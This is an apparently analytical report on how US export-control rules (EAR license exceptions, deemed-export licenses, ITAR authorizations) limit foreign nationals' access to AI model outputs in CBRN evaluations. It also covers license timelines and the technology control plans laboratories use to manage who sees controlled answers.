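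Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", which Congress protects from control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions. The export statute has no matching protection, so this was not Legion's best argument against the June letter. The protection would matter most if the government tried to replace the export order with a sanctions order. The Treasury Department already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it has a more direct precedent for controlling a service than the Commerce Department.

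Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended without a ruling on that question, so a company that receives a similar letter can cite the cloud opinions and the objections above, but no judgment from this case. It would also have to decide within hours whether to risk strict liability while it contested the letter.

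### Other developers' models

On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step. The government thus got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. HSF Kramer doubts that the review process under Executive Order 14409 is really voluntary when a developer that disagrees with the government may receive an export order days later.

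The House members asked whether the department had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers. Because such letters are private and do not appear on published control lists, outsiders cannot rule out that another developer has received one. An evaluation firm that works with unreleased models should therefore ask each developer whether a letter applies to its model.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control using the 0Y521 series, a category on the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet. BIS could then state which abilities or technical thresholds trigger a license requirement for any developer's model. Laboratories could check a model against that standard before giving foreign testers access, and BIS could include an exception for safety testing from the start.

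## Licenses and exceptions under the Commerce Department's rules

A laboratory that wants to show a controlled test report to a foreign colleague does not always need to apply to the Commerce Department for a license. It should first check whether the technology requires a license for the colleague's country. If it does, the laboratory should check whether a license exception applies, and apply for a license only if none does. These checks take only as long as the legal analysis, but getting a license can take months.

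### Reading the Country Chart

Part 738 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, pairs the control list with a chart of countries. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as chemical and biological weapons (CB), nuclear nonproliferation (NP) or national security (NS), usually with a column number. The exporter finds the recipient's country on the chart and needs a license if any of those columns has an X. For a deemed export, the relevant country is that of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Production technology for Nipah virus, which falls under CB Column 2, needs no license for a colleague from Canada or another Australia Group country, but needs one for a Brazilian or Chinese colleague.

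The usual count of 43 members includes the European Union, since a 2018 Commerce rule, reproduced by vLex, lists 42 countries and the EU. Nationals of the 41 countries other than the United States can receive Column 2 technology without a license. Bloomfield and colleagues think this may be enough for laboratories whose foreign testers come mainly from those countries.

In its April 2026 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security still controlled ricin and saxitoxin technology for every country. Under section 742.2 of the EAR (*Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*), Column 2 also covers technology for using some laboratory equipment, including certain nucleic acid synthesizers. If the team includes a Brazilian, a reviewer who checks a transcript only for pathogens could miss a controlled passage about running such equipment.

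An export may still need a license despite a blank cell on the chart if one of the end-use rules in part 744 applies, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sent the company an is-informed letter. A laboratory that is unsure of the control code can request a formal classification, which BIS has 14 calendar days to answer under part 750, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. The laboratory could get an answer key classified this way, because the key exists before the test, but not a transcript that a foreign tester reads as the model writes it.

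### Exceptions for government work

If the chart shows an X, an exporter can look for an exception in part 740, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exceptions*. An exporter who uses an exception certifies that all its conditions are met. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* sets limits that apply to every exception. BIS can revoke any exception without notice, and none can authorize the release of information that another agency exclusively controls, such as ITAR technical data. If BIS controlled AI models through the temporary 0Y521 series, the only exceptions would be for official use by the US government and any that BIS wrote for that entry.

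Four exceptions could matter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing: GOV, TSR, STA and TSU. (ACE covers cybersecurity items, and AIA applied to model weights under the entry that BIS has since deleted.)

GOV covers the most CBRN technology, but a government has to be involved. The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the text of GOV, which has several permissions with different exclusions.

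A federal agency can export technology for its own official use, or to carry out a lawful program with a foreign government. People who provide scientific support to the agency under contract have the same permission if they work in a government facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision. A company's red team working in the company's own office would not qualify.

A company can also transfer technology to carry out a contract with a federal agency, if the contract provides for that technology. This permission excludes some military technology but not chemical or biological technology. If a federal agency hired an AI company to test its own model for biological risks, and the contract provided for sharing the results with a named British specialist, the company could arguably send her the passages on ricin without a license. The Defense and Energy Departments can also authorize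 an export by directing it in writing.

The permission that seems most suitable for a joint test by two countries lets a company support a cooperative program between the US government and a foreign one, but it excludes anything controlled for CB or Chemical Weapons Convention (CW) reasons.

GOV also covers "cooperating governments", which are the governments of Singapore, Taiwan and the countries in Country Group A:1 (a list of partners that includes Britain). Their agencies can receive most items for official use within a cooperating country's territory. The exclusions include NP-controlled technology and cybersecurity items, but not CB-controlled technology. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it should be able to receive a report containing ricin technology in London. It is less clear whether GOV would cover one of its staff reading the report in California.

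Bloomfield and colleagues describe License Exception GOV as a route for foreign agencies that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefense. But the exception's provision for cooperating governments requires only official use, not participation in such work. It does not cover a private testing firm, even one that a cooperating government recommends.

### Exceptions for partner countries

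The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software under restriction (TSR)* describes a license exception that applies only to technology that needs a license solely for national security reasons, and only if the control entry allows it. The technology must go to a destination in Country Group B, a broad list of countries, other than Sudan or Ukraine. The recipient must first promise in writing not to release it to nationals of certain countries, including China. TSR does not cover technology controlled for chemical and biological weapons, Chemical Weapons Convention or nuclear nonproliferation reasons, so it cannot be used for the CBRN parts of an evaluation. It could help with a question about some electronics.

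STA looks more promising. The eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, as of August 2026, covers nationals of the close US partners in Country Group A:5 and can be used for items controlled for several reasons, including CB and NP. For a release within the United States, the laboratory must notify the recipient in writing that the EAR limit further disclosure, and both must keep a copy. A clause in a non-disclosure agreement can serve as this notice if the limits don't expire with the agreement.

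STA's exclusions remove most of what a biological evaluation would need. STA does not cover production technology for listed pathogens or ricin, any disposal technology under 1E351, or anything controlled for CW reasons. It does cover technology for most other listed toxins, but people from A:5 countries rarely need the exception for that, because most of those countries belong to the Australia Group. STA is therefore little help in biology when a citizen of a close ally needs a license. Dual-use nuclear technology controlled only for NP reasons can qualify for STA, but technology under the Energy Department's Part 810 cannot.

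The biological exclusions also appear to contain a drafting error. In December 2024 BIS added a toxin to its list, which moved ricin and saxitoxin to paragraphs d.15 and d.16, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). BIS updated the numbers in section 742.2, but the August 2026 text of STA still excludes d.14 and d.15. Read literally, that exclusion covers ricin but no longer covers production technology for saxitoxin. A laboratory would be unwise to plan a test program around the gap, because BIS could close it at any time.

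STA also cannot replace a license that part 744 requires. Anthropic therefore could not have used it where the June 2026 letter required a license on military-intelligence grounds, even for Canadian or British employees.

### University employees

The eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* allows American universities, but not AI companies, to release technology and source code in the United States to foreign nationals who are their genuine, full-time, regular employees. The employee must have a permanent residence in the United States throughout the employment, which presumably means a home rather than a green card, since green-card holders need no exception. The employee cannot be a national of a country in Country Group D:5, which covers arms-embargoed countries, and the university must tell the employee in writing not to pass the technology to other foreign nationals without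 authorization.

The exclusions cover encryption technology, missile technology and releases that conflict with part 744, but not technology controlled for CB reasons. A Canadian on a university's permanent research staff could therefore receive production technology for ricin without a license, while a Canadian at an AI company would need one. Most students and short-term visitors are not regular employees. The release also has to come from the university, so an AI company that wants the university's Canadian researcher to see an answer key should give it to the university, which can then decide whether she qualifies.

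Other parts of TSU are narrower. One covers operation technology, which is the minimum needed to install, run, maintain or repair a lawfully exported item. It excludes technology for development and production, so it does not cover recipes for making pathogens. Another part lets a company send a recipient bug fixes for software it lawfully exported to them, as long as the fixes do not add functions. This would allow the company to repair a controlled testing tool but not to add a new attack module.

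TSU also covers copies of technology that the same recipient was already authorized to receive, including revised copies if the changes are purely editorial. A laboratory could correct the spelling in a licensed report and send it again, but TSU would not cover answers added from a second round of testing.

Just Security points out that there are no equivalent exceptions for Chinese nationals like those for partner countries, though China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. If the chart requires a license for China, a laboratory will usually have to apply for one before sharing the technology with a Chinese employee.

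### Applying for a deemed-export license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. BIS returns applications that name several people, so a laboratory with six foreign testers who need licenses must file six applications through BIS's online system.

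1. *Identify the person.* The laboratory uploads a current passport, visa and work authorization. The resume gives the person's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residence, education, jobs, research, publications and military service. It must explain any gaps. BIS uses all of this to judge the risk that the technology will reach unauthorized users.
2. *Describe the technology.* The laboratory gives the control code and explains how the person will receive the technology and what she will do with it. "For research purposes" is not sufficient. It also lists every place where she will work and says whether comparable technology is available abroad. BIS requires a dollar value too, but a nominal $1 will do.
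3. *Describe the safeguards.* A separate technology control plan explains how the laboratory will keep the technology from foreign persons who are not authorized to receive it.

The hardest part of the application is describing the technology, because the laboratory has to do it before anyone knows what the model will produce. A license authorizes only the items, uses and parties described in the application and its supporting letters. If the application mentions production technology for two viruses and the model gives an answer containing controlled technology for a third, the license may not cover that answer. The laboratory should describe the whole range of subjects in its test plan, including what graders and safeguard engineers will see. But a very broad description could be harder to approve, because BIS asks applicants to define and limit the technology.

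BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. For chemical and biological technology, it also applies the "material contribution" test that it uses for weapons-related support. It considers the person's reliability as well as the stated use. BIS applies an additional review policy to applications for China and generally refuses those for Russia and Belarus.

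These standards favor a well-supervised test with a clear defensive purpose. But BIS assesses the technology as well as the purpose, and an effective test may reveal the details that most concern its licensing officers.

### The review timetable

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application. The Shield, an interagency group chaired by the State Department, considers chemical and biological cases, and another group considers nuclear ones. Part 750 sets the following time limits, counted in calendar days from the day BIS registers a complete application.

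| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals again and the Export Administration Review Board decides | 5 + 11 | 85 |
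| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection, so one slow office should not hold up an application indefinitely. But the wait can exceed the limits in the table, because the count pauses while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, investigates the recipient through government channels, or seeks assurances from a foreign government. If the applicant explains the model, the test and the likely outputs badly, answering BIS's questions could add weeks to the wait.

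If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant within five days of that decision and explain what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Just Security notes that the employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

### Duration, visas and changes

A BIS license generally lasts four years. BIS can set a different period when it issues the license, and a laboratory can ask for a longer one when it applies or while the license is still valid. Part 750 gives a multi-year project as an example of a good reason for a longer period. An extension request cannot also change the people or countries on the license. Once a license has expired, the laboratory needs a new one.

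A deemed export license can end before its printed expiration date because BIS's standard rider makes it valid only while the foreign national has a valid visa and the required work authorization. For example, a four-year license for a tester ends after two years if her visa and work authorization expire then and she does not renew them.

The rider's wording could also end the license for someone who is still working lawfully. A visa lets a person seek entry to the United States, and people can often stay and work after it expires if their immigration status remains valid. BIS may not mean to end the license then, but it refers to the visa and the work authorization separately. An employer in this position should ask BIS before the visa expires.

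The standard conditions require a yearly report on the tester's immigration and employment status, though BIS may waive it for a visit of less than a year. The tester must certify in writing that she understands the license and will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorization the EAR require. When she renews her visa, the employer uploads the new one with the yearly report. BIS warns that employers often report "no change" when the documents on file have expired.

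Changes in the tester's work or status have different consequences.

- *New duties.* If she moves from grading questions about viruses to work on nuclear technology outside the license, the laboratory needs authorization for that technology before she sees it. Part 750 allows minor changes without a new filing, such as a correction to the price, but a new kind of technology is not among them.
- *A new employer.* The license belongs to the laboratory that applied for it. If she leaves, the laboratory reports her departure, and her next employer has to do its own analysis.
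- *A US green card.* She no longer needs a deemed-export license, and BIS ends the yearly reports.
- *A new foreign nationality or permanent residence.* The laboratory has to consult the chart again. If a Brazilian with a license for Nipah virus technology becomes a permanent resident of Canada, she no longer needs the license for it. If a Canadian becomes a citizen of Brazil, she may need one for the first time.

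BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice.

### Repeated transfers under one license

Bloomfield and colleagues note that BIS can issue multiyear authorizations for repeated transfers to specified foreign parties. The ordinary four-year license already allows this. BIS limits the quantity of goods on a license but not the amount of technology, so a tester can read hundreds of controlled transcripts under one license if its description covers them all.

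A license covers the technology that the tester may see, and nothing in the guidelines ties it to the AI model that produces that technology. A carefully written license for biological testing could therefore remain useful through several generations of models, unless BIS adds a condition limiting it to one model.

A license for an organization abroad can cover more people than a license for an individual. If BIS authorizes a release to an evaluation firm in London, the license also covers the firm's permanent and regular foreign employees at the approved facility, unless a license condition excludes them. So a laboratory might need one license for ten testers at the London firm but ten licenses if it employed the same people in San Francisco. Freelance specialists would probably not count as regular employees of either the firm or the laboratory.

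The next table compares the routes for cases where the information falls under the EAR and part 744 does not require a separate license.

| Route | Who and what qualifies | Duration | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license required | Australia Group nationals, for most biological technology but not ricin or saxitoxin production | Until the control or the person's country changes | None after classification |
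| GOV, US government work | Agencies and some contractors; CB technology under some permissions | While the work meets the conditions | Time to arrange the contract or written direction |
| GOV, cooperating governments | Their agencies, for official use in cooperating territory; CB technology but not NP | While the conditions hold | None after classification |
| TSR | Recipients in most Country Group B countries; no CBRN technology | While the conditions hold | Time to get the written assurance |
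| STA | A:5 nationals; some NP technology, little in biology | While the conditions hold | Time to give written notice |
| TSU, university staff | Regular employees from outside D:5; CB technology included | During qualifying employment | Time to give written notice |
| Individual license | One named person, for the technology described | Usually four years, if visa and work authorization remain valid | Up to 39 days without a dispute, 90 with one, plus pauses |

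### Waiting times and short evaluations

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that BIS's average speed in processing license applications fell between the start of 2025 and June 2026. The law firm attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. It gives no average in days, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. Recent figures for deemed exports alone, such as the number of applications, the applicants' nationalities and the approval rate, are hard to find.

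The best available estimate of the wait for a first license is therefore Bloomfield and colleagues' "month or more," which is consistent with the timetable. A larger budget may not shorten the wait. Miller & Chevalier reports a $44 million increase for 2026, but Congress provided it for enforcement, and BIS has begun hiring mainly agents and overseas officers.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and wants its biological evaluation done in three weeks. If BIS registered a tester's application that day, the other departments would have until April 9 to make their recommendations, more than two weeks after the evaluation was due to end. BIS can approve emergency applications, but the company would have to persuade it that a product deadline was an emergency. An emergency license also expires no later than the end of the next calendar month after it is issued.

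The company can avoid much of this delay by applying before the model exists. That is practical for permanent staff who test every new model, because a license that takes a month or two to get could cover them for four years. It works badly for an outside specialist whom the company needs only after a surprising result. If the model gives a plausible new answer about ricin and the person best able to judge it is a Canadian in San Francisco, the company may have to delay the release until she can lawfully read the answer, or release the model without her assessment.

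## Authorizations under the State Department's arms rules

A colleague from a friendly country can often receive dual-use technology without a license. That is rarely true of technical data under the ITAR, because the ITAR has no equivalent of the Country Chart. Unless an exemption applies, a release to a Canadian needs approval from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), just as a release to a Brazilian does. The exemptions generally don't cover biological agents, so an AI company that tests for biological weapons risk must either keep any technical data among US persons or get DDTC's approval.

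A company generally must register with DDTC before it can get a license. According to a guide from MSBDC, a small-business development center, anyone in the United States who makes or exports defense articles, or furnishes defense services, must register and keep records for five years. Registration alone does not permit any export. An AI laboratory that has never made anything military may not have registered, so its first application could take longer than it expects.

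### Licenses for foreign employees

The DSP-5 is the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' (DDTC) standard license for permanent exports of unclassified defense articles, including technical data. A laboratory could use one to send a finished test report to a firm in London. American employers can also use a DSP-5 to share technical data with their foreign staff. Under DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012), one license per employee covers all the technical data and defense services that the job involves.

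The guidance applies to regular employees, whom the American company alone pays, insures and promotes. It excludes people on secondment, so a British official on loan from the AI Security Institute would need a different authorization, even if she did the same work alongside licensed employees.

The employer submits the employee's passport, work authorization, resume and job description, and lists every nationality she holds. It also describes the technical data in detail, with copies "as necessary". The employee signs a non-disclosure agreement, in which she acknowledges that any accidental transfer of technical data outside the license is a violation and promises to report it. Such a transfer might be a misdirected email at an aerospace company, but in a model test it could happen whenever an answer goes beyond the licensed subject.

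Under the eCFR's *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, as of August 2026, a license lasts four years, or until the exporter has shipped the total value or quantity it authorizes. Under DDTC's 2012 guidance, an employee's license ends sooner if her authorized stay in the United States ends. The guidance is less strict than BIS's rider because the license continues while she waits for her work authorization to be renewed, as long as there is no lapse. If she will stay in the job after the license expires, the employer must apply for a new one at least 60 days beforehand.

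A licensed employee may also work with other organizations within the scope of her license, if her employer tells them about her status. If an American testing firm wants to show her its own technical data, either the firm or her employer can take responsibility for the authorization. If she will deal directly with a foreign organization, her employer's agreement with that organization must list her nationality.

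### Technical assistance agreements

A DSP-5 can cover a report sent abroad, but collaboration usually also involves advice. If the advice amounts to a defense service, such as help with a military biological agent, the laboratory ordinarily needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract-like document that DDTC approves and all the parties then sign.

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco and an evaluation firm in London want to test each new model for knowledge of military agents. One agreement could cover years of prompts, reports and discussions, but it would have to be specific. *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022), from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), limits an approval to the commodities and systems that the agreement specifically identifies. DDTC considers "family of systems" too vague and warns against the phrase "including but not limited to". This specificity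 is easier to provide in a contract about one radar than in an agreement to test what a model knows.

The agreement must also list the countries where transfers will take place. If the two teams meet in Paris, the list must include France. A group with members across the European Union should name each country, because DDTC does not accept "EU" without a definition. The London firm's employees from other countries must also be covered, through either DDTC's vetting or the screening that section 126.18 allows.

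The parties can choose any term up to ten years, counted from the current calendar year. An amendment can extend the agreement to ten years from the year they request it, if they do so at least 60 days before expiry. The agreement's actual expiry date is in the first condition of DDTC's approval, not the 48-month default shown on DDTC's electronic form. The ten-year limit comes from the February 2022 guidelines, which DDTC can revise more easily than it can amend the four-year rule for licenses.

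Steptoe's *Expired MLA or TAA* explains that after an agreement ends, the foreign parties may generally keep using the technical data, and exchanging it among themselves, for the purpose DDTC approved. The London firm could therefore keep scoring models with an old answer key, but the Americans would need new approval to help the firm correct it if that help was a defense service.

### Classified data

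If a federal agency gives a laboratory classified threat information for designing a test, the laboratory needs a DSP-85 rather than a DSP-5 to share it with a foreign employee. The laboratory and the employee must also sign a DSP-83, a certificate that restricts further transfer and use, and DDTC may ask the employee's government to sign as well. The laboratory must still follow the separate rules for protecting classified information.

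| Authorization | What it permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-5 | Export of the unclassified technical data it describes | Four years, or until the authorized value or quantity runs out |
| DSP-5 for an employee | Technical data and defense services for one foreign employee | Four years, or the authorized stay if shorter |
| Technical assistance agreement | Continuing exchange of data and assistance among the parties | Up to ten years, with extensions |
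| DSP-85 | Export of classified technical data | Four years; for an employee, the authorized stay if shorter |

### The exemption for Australia and Britain

As of June 2026, section 126.7 lets eligible parties in Australia, Britain and the United States share technical data and provide defense services without a license, according to the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*. Eligible parties include US persons registered with DDTC, national government agencies, and "Authorized Users", which are organizations vetted through an intergovernmental process. More than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorized Users by December 2025, according to the State Department's final rule on GovInfo. Britain's AI Security Institute should be eligible without becoming an Authorized User because it is part of a national government department.

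However, the Excluded Technology List, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* reproduces as of December 2025, excludes the chemical and biological agents in Category XIV(a) and (b) of the Munitions List, together with directly related technical data and defense services. It also excludes much missile technology and all of Category XVI, which covers nuclear weapons. The institute can therefore receive data on some conventional weapons without a license, but not the data that matter most in a test for chemical, biological or nuclear risk.

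The exemption also works poorly for individual employees. A British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is not a US person, and being British does not make her an Authorized User. Her employer would need a DSP-5 license to show her data that it could send to an eligible firm in London without a license.

The State Department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years. It could consider defensive testing in one of those reviews, but changing the American list would not change the exclusion lists that Britain and Australia keep.

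### The exemptions for Canada and universities

The Canadian exemption in section 126.5 covers certain exports for end use in Canada. FindLaw's copy of the section shows that the exemption has its own exclusions, listed in Supplement No. 1 to part 126. Bloomfield and colleagues confirm that these exclusions, too, cover controlled information about biological agents. Even for other subjects, the exemption is of little use to a Canadian who reads test results in California, because she is not using them in Canada.

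Section 125.4(b)(10) covers more subject matter but far fewer employers. It lets an American university disclose unclassified technical data in the United States to its full-time, regular employees, on much the same conditions as the Commerce Department's exception TSU. The employees cannot be nationals of a country under the State Department's denial policy.

The exemption does not single out biological agents, so a university's full-time Canadian researcher might be allowed to read a passage that her counterpart at an AI company could not. But it covers only disclosures of data, not broader assistance with a weapon.

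### The policy of denial

Applying for a license is not a realistic option for some researchers. Under section 126.1, the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China, Iran and other listed countries. The State Department also considers past citizenships under the ITAR, so the policy covers a Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago.

A MacroPolo talent survey cited by Just Security found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had studied in China as undergraduates, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. Many of them presumably have green cards or US citizenship, so the policy affects fewer people than these figures might suggest, but it could still rule out a large share of a laboratory's technical staff.

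Most exemptions do not apply to the listed countries. The State Department rewrote section 126.1(a) in 2025 to clarify when they do, but DLA Piper (2025) found no substantive change. DDTC's guidelines for agreements give foreign firms a procedure for requesting vetting of nationals from these countries, but a laboratory should not plan a test that depends on approval.

The list can change. Syria left it on October 1, 2026, and the State Department now considers Syrian requests case by case, according to Naharnet's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026). An employer still needs a license to share technical data with a Syrian tester, but now has some chance of getting one.

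Anyone who knows of an actual transfer to a listed country, including one made by mistake, must inform DDTC immediately. If a Chinese employee reads technical data in a model's answer, the laboratory cannot wait until its next compliance review to decide whether to report it.

### Processing times

A first authorization from DDTC, like one from BIS, can take a month or more. For exports to Britain, Australia or Canada that no exemption covers, DDTC has 30 days to process an application related to a government-to-government agreement and 45 days to process any other. Those limits apply to exports from the United States, but not to a British firm's later request to pass on data it has received.

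The State Department examined three months of license requests for Australia and Britain and found that about 18 percent involved excluded technology. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. At that pace, a British firm could receive a report before a three-week evaluation ended.

The average is a poor guide to how long a novel request would take, because it covers excluded technology of every kind. Officials may need more time to consider a request to share whatever a new model writes about military pathogens. A laboratory with a French or Brazilian specialist cannot rely on the 30- and 45-day limits.

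### Commodity jurisdiction requests

A commodity jurisdiction request, in which a laboratory asks DDTC to decide which regime applies, suits an answer key, a fixed set of questions or a saved transcript. BIS's 14-day classification cannot replace it, because the State Department decides what belongs on the Munitions List. Until DDTC decides, the laboratory should treat the document as technical data.

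The boundary between the regimes also changes. When DDTC revised the Munitions List in 2025, it said that some of the items it removed might come under the Commerce Department's rules, and urged exporters who were unsure to consider requesting a determination, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025). A laboratory that relies on an old determination should check whether the relevant entry has changed.

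DDTC's determination about one transcript does not classify the next, and DDTC cannot classify an answer before the model produces it. But a laboratory could submit a few borderline transcripts from an older model and use the results to train its reviewers. A final decision may take more than 45 days, so this would help the laboratory prepare for later tests but would not clear the current one.

### A question whose answer could fall under either regime

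Suppose a Canadian researcher in San Francisco asks an unreleased model about a listed virus. The answer might be textbook biology, which neither regime controls. It might contain production technology controlled under the EAR, which she can receive without a license because she is Canadian. Or it might contain technical data about a military agent, which she cannot receive without DDTC's approval. The same prompt could produce any of these answers, and she will have read the answer before anyone can classify it.

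Her employer could take the risk. If she reads 2,000 answers and one in 500 contains ITAR technical data, that would mean four unlicensed releases, with a maximum civil penalty of about $5 million in total. The real rate could be zero or much higher, and the laboratory cannot know it before testing.

A DSP-5 would be safer. Since she is a permanent employee, one license could cover her work on several generations of models. It would be hard to give DDTC a detailed description of data that the model has not yet produced. US persons could first put the same questions to an older model and attach the controlled answers to the application as samples. DDTC might still want more detail, and a license for data on biological agents would not cover an unexpected answer about missile guidance.

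Without a license, she could suggest prompts while a US person runs them, reads the answers and shows her only those outside the ITAR. This avoids the release but weakens the test. A skilled red-teamer chooses each question based on the last answer, and the US person would withhold the answers on which her judgment matters most. If the US person misclassifies a passage, the laboratory is still liable.

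She could also write questions and scoring criteria from her own knowledge and never see the results. This way of involving her carries the least legal risk, but she could not judge whether an unfamiliar answer would work.

This researcher would probably do best to apply for the DSP-5 well before the model is ready and have a US person screen the answers until the license arrives. The State Department is unlikely to grant that license for a colleague who has ever held Chinese or Iranian citizenship. Just Security suggests that laboratories may need to keep such employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, including some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, while letting them use the model for other work. These employees could still write questions for those evaluations, as long as nobody shows them controlled answers.

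## Running a test team that includes foreign nationals

A laboratory that can't get every license in time can still use foreign testers if it controls which answers each of them sees. Defense contractors and universities do this with a written technology control plan, which sets out who may reach controlled information and how the organization limits, records and checks their access. BIS requires a plan with every application for a deemed-export license. A laboratory also needs one for testers who have no license, to keep controlled answers away from them.

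### The parts of a control plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six parts of a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. According to *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, a guide for research institutions, the ITAR prescribe few exact security measures. A laboratory can therefore build one plan around the Bureau's list and use it for both the EAR and the ITAR.

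Management commitment should mean that someone senior signs the plan and can stop a test. In an AI company, this person has to be able to overrule whoever set the release date. The plan also needs to state the basic facts of the project. The University of Pittsburgh's plans identify the controlled technology, the sponsors and each participant's nationality, and describe security after the project ends. A laboratory could easily forget the last item, but transcripts stay controlled after the evaluation is over.

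Physical security at an aerospace company mostly means locked rooms and badges. AI testers also have to consider who can see their screens. If five people watch one display while a model answers, the laboratory can show only what the least-authorized of them is allowed to see.

Information security differs most from practice in other industries. Other industries log who opened which stored file, but a model can create controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log prompts and outputs. These logs discourage misuse, help a laboratory find violations, and provide the records it needs if it decides to report one to the government.

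A log records a release but can't prevent it. It also becomes the largest collection of controlled passages in the building, and the engineer who maintains it may be a foreign person, whose access to the log could itself be a release.

Indirect access is easy to miss. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to trace every internal tool, automated workflow and software agent that might send requests to a restricted model. The same advice applies inside a laboratory. If a coding assistant passes hard questions to the unreleased model in the background, a foreign engineer can receive that model's answers without opening it.

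Training should cover what a tester does when an answer moves into a subject she isn't cleared for. She should stop reading, close the window and report it. Forwarding the passage to a friend to ask whether it is controlled could be a second release.

To check its own compliance, a team can have a US person review a random sample of the transcripts that foreign testers have read. If she finds no unauthorized release in 300 transcripts, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. Even then, a set of 2,000 transcripts could still contain up to 20 violations.

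### Vetting people according to their access

Just Security proposes that laboratories vet staff more deeply the more harm their access could do, as the government does with its own positions.

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government restricted-party lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or running CBRN or cyber evaluations | Review of substantive contacts with certain countries |
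| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and criteria adapted from the government's security-clearance guidelines |

The middle level is based partly on the ITAR. The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, as of June 2026, lets an approved foreign organization share unclassified technical data with employees of other nationalities if it screens them and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. The organization must screen for "substantive contacts" with countries under the State Department's restrictions, such as regular travel, a residence, a salary, business relationships or continuing contact with their nationals. Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but one with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to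 pose a risk of diversion unless DDTC decides otherwise. The organization must keep its screening records for five years.

An American laboratory can copy this test but can't rely on the exemption for its own staff, because section 126.18 covers only employees of foreign organizations. The section also sets less restrictive rules for regular employees who are nationals exclusively of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. A Canadian at an approved firm in London might therefore read technical data under her employer's authorization, but she would need her own DSP-5 license if she worked for a San Francisco laboratory.

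The test is also less neutral about nationality than it looks. A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so does an American with Chinese in-laws. A laboratory that applied the wording mechanically would flag nearly every Chinese employee and many citizens, so it should treat a contact as a reason to ask more questions. The laboratory uses the review to decide whom to trust with access, but a release to someone who passes may still require a license.

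### The offer of government help

Companies are poorly placed to investigate foreign intelligence ties. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting. The agencies had 120 days, until October 3.

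The memorandum doesn't define the vetting or give a company an enforceable right to it. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources, but an employee could lose her role because of a mistake that neither she nor her employer can see. A favorable recommendation might support an export license application, since BIS weighs the risk that the person will divert the technology, but it wouldn't replace the license.

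The same list of possible help includes joint red-team exercises. For licensing, these exercises could be more useful than the vetting, because License Exception GOV might cover biological technology that a laboratory shares under a federal contract.

### Hiring law and background checks

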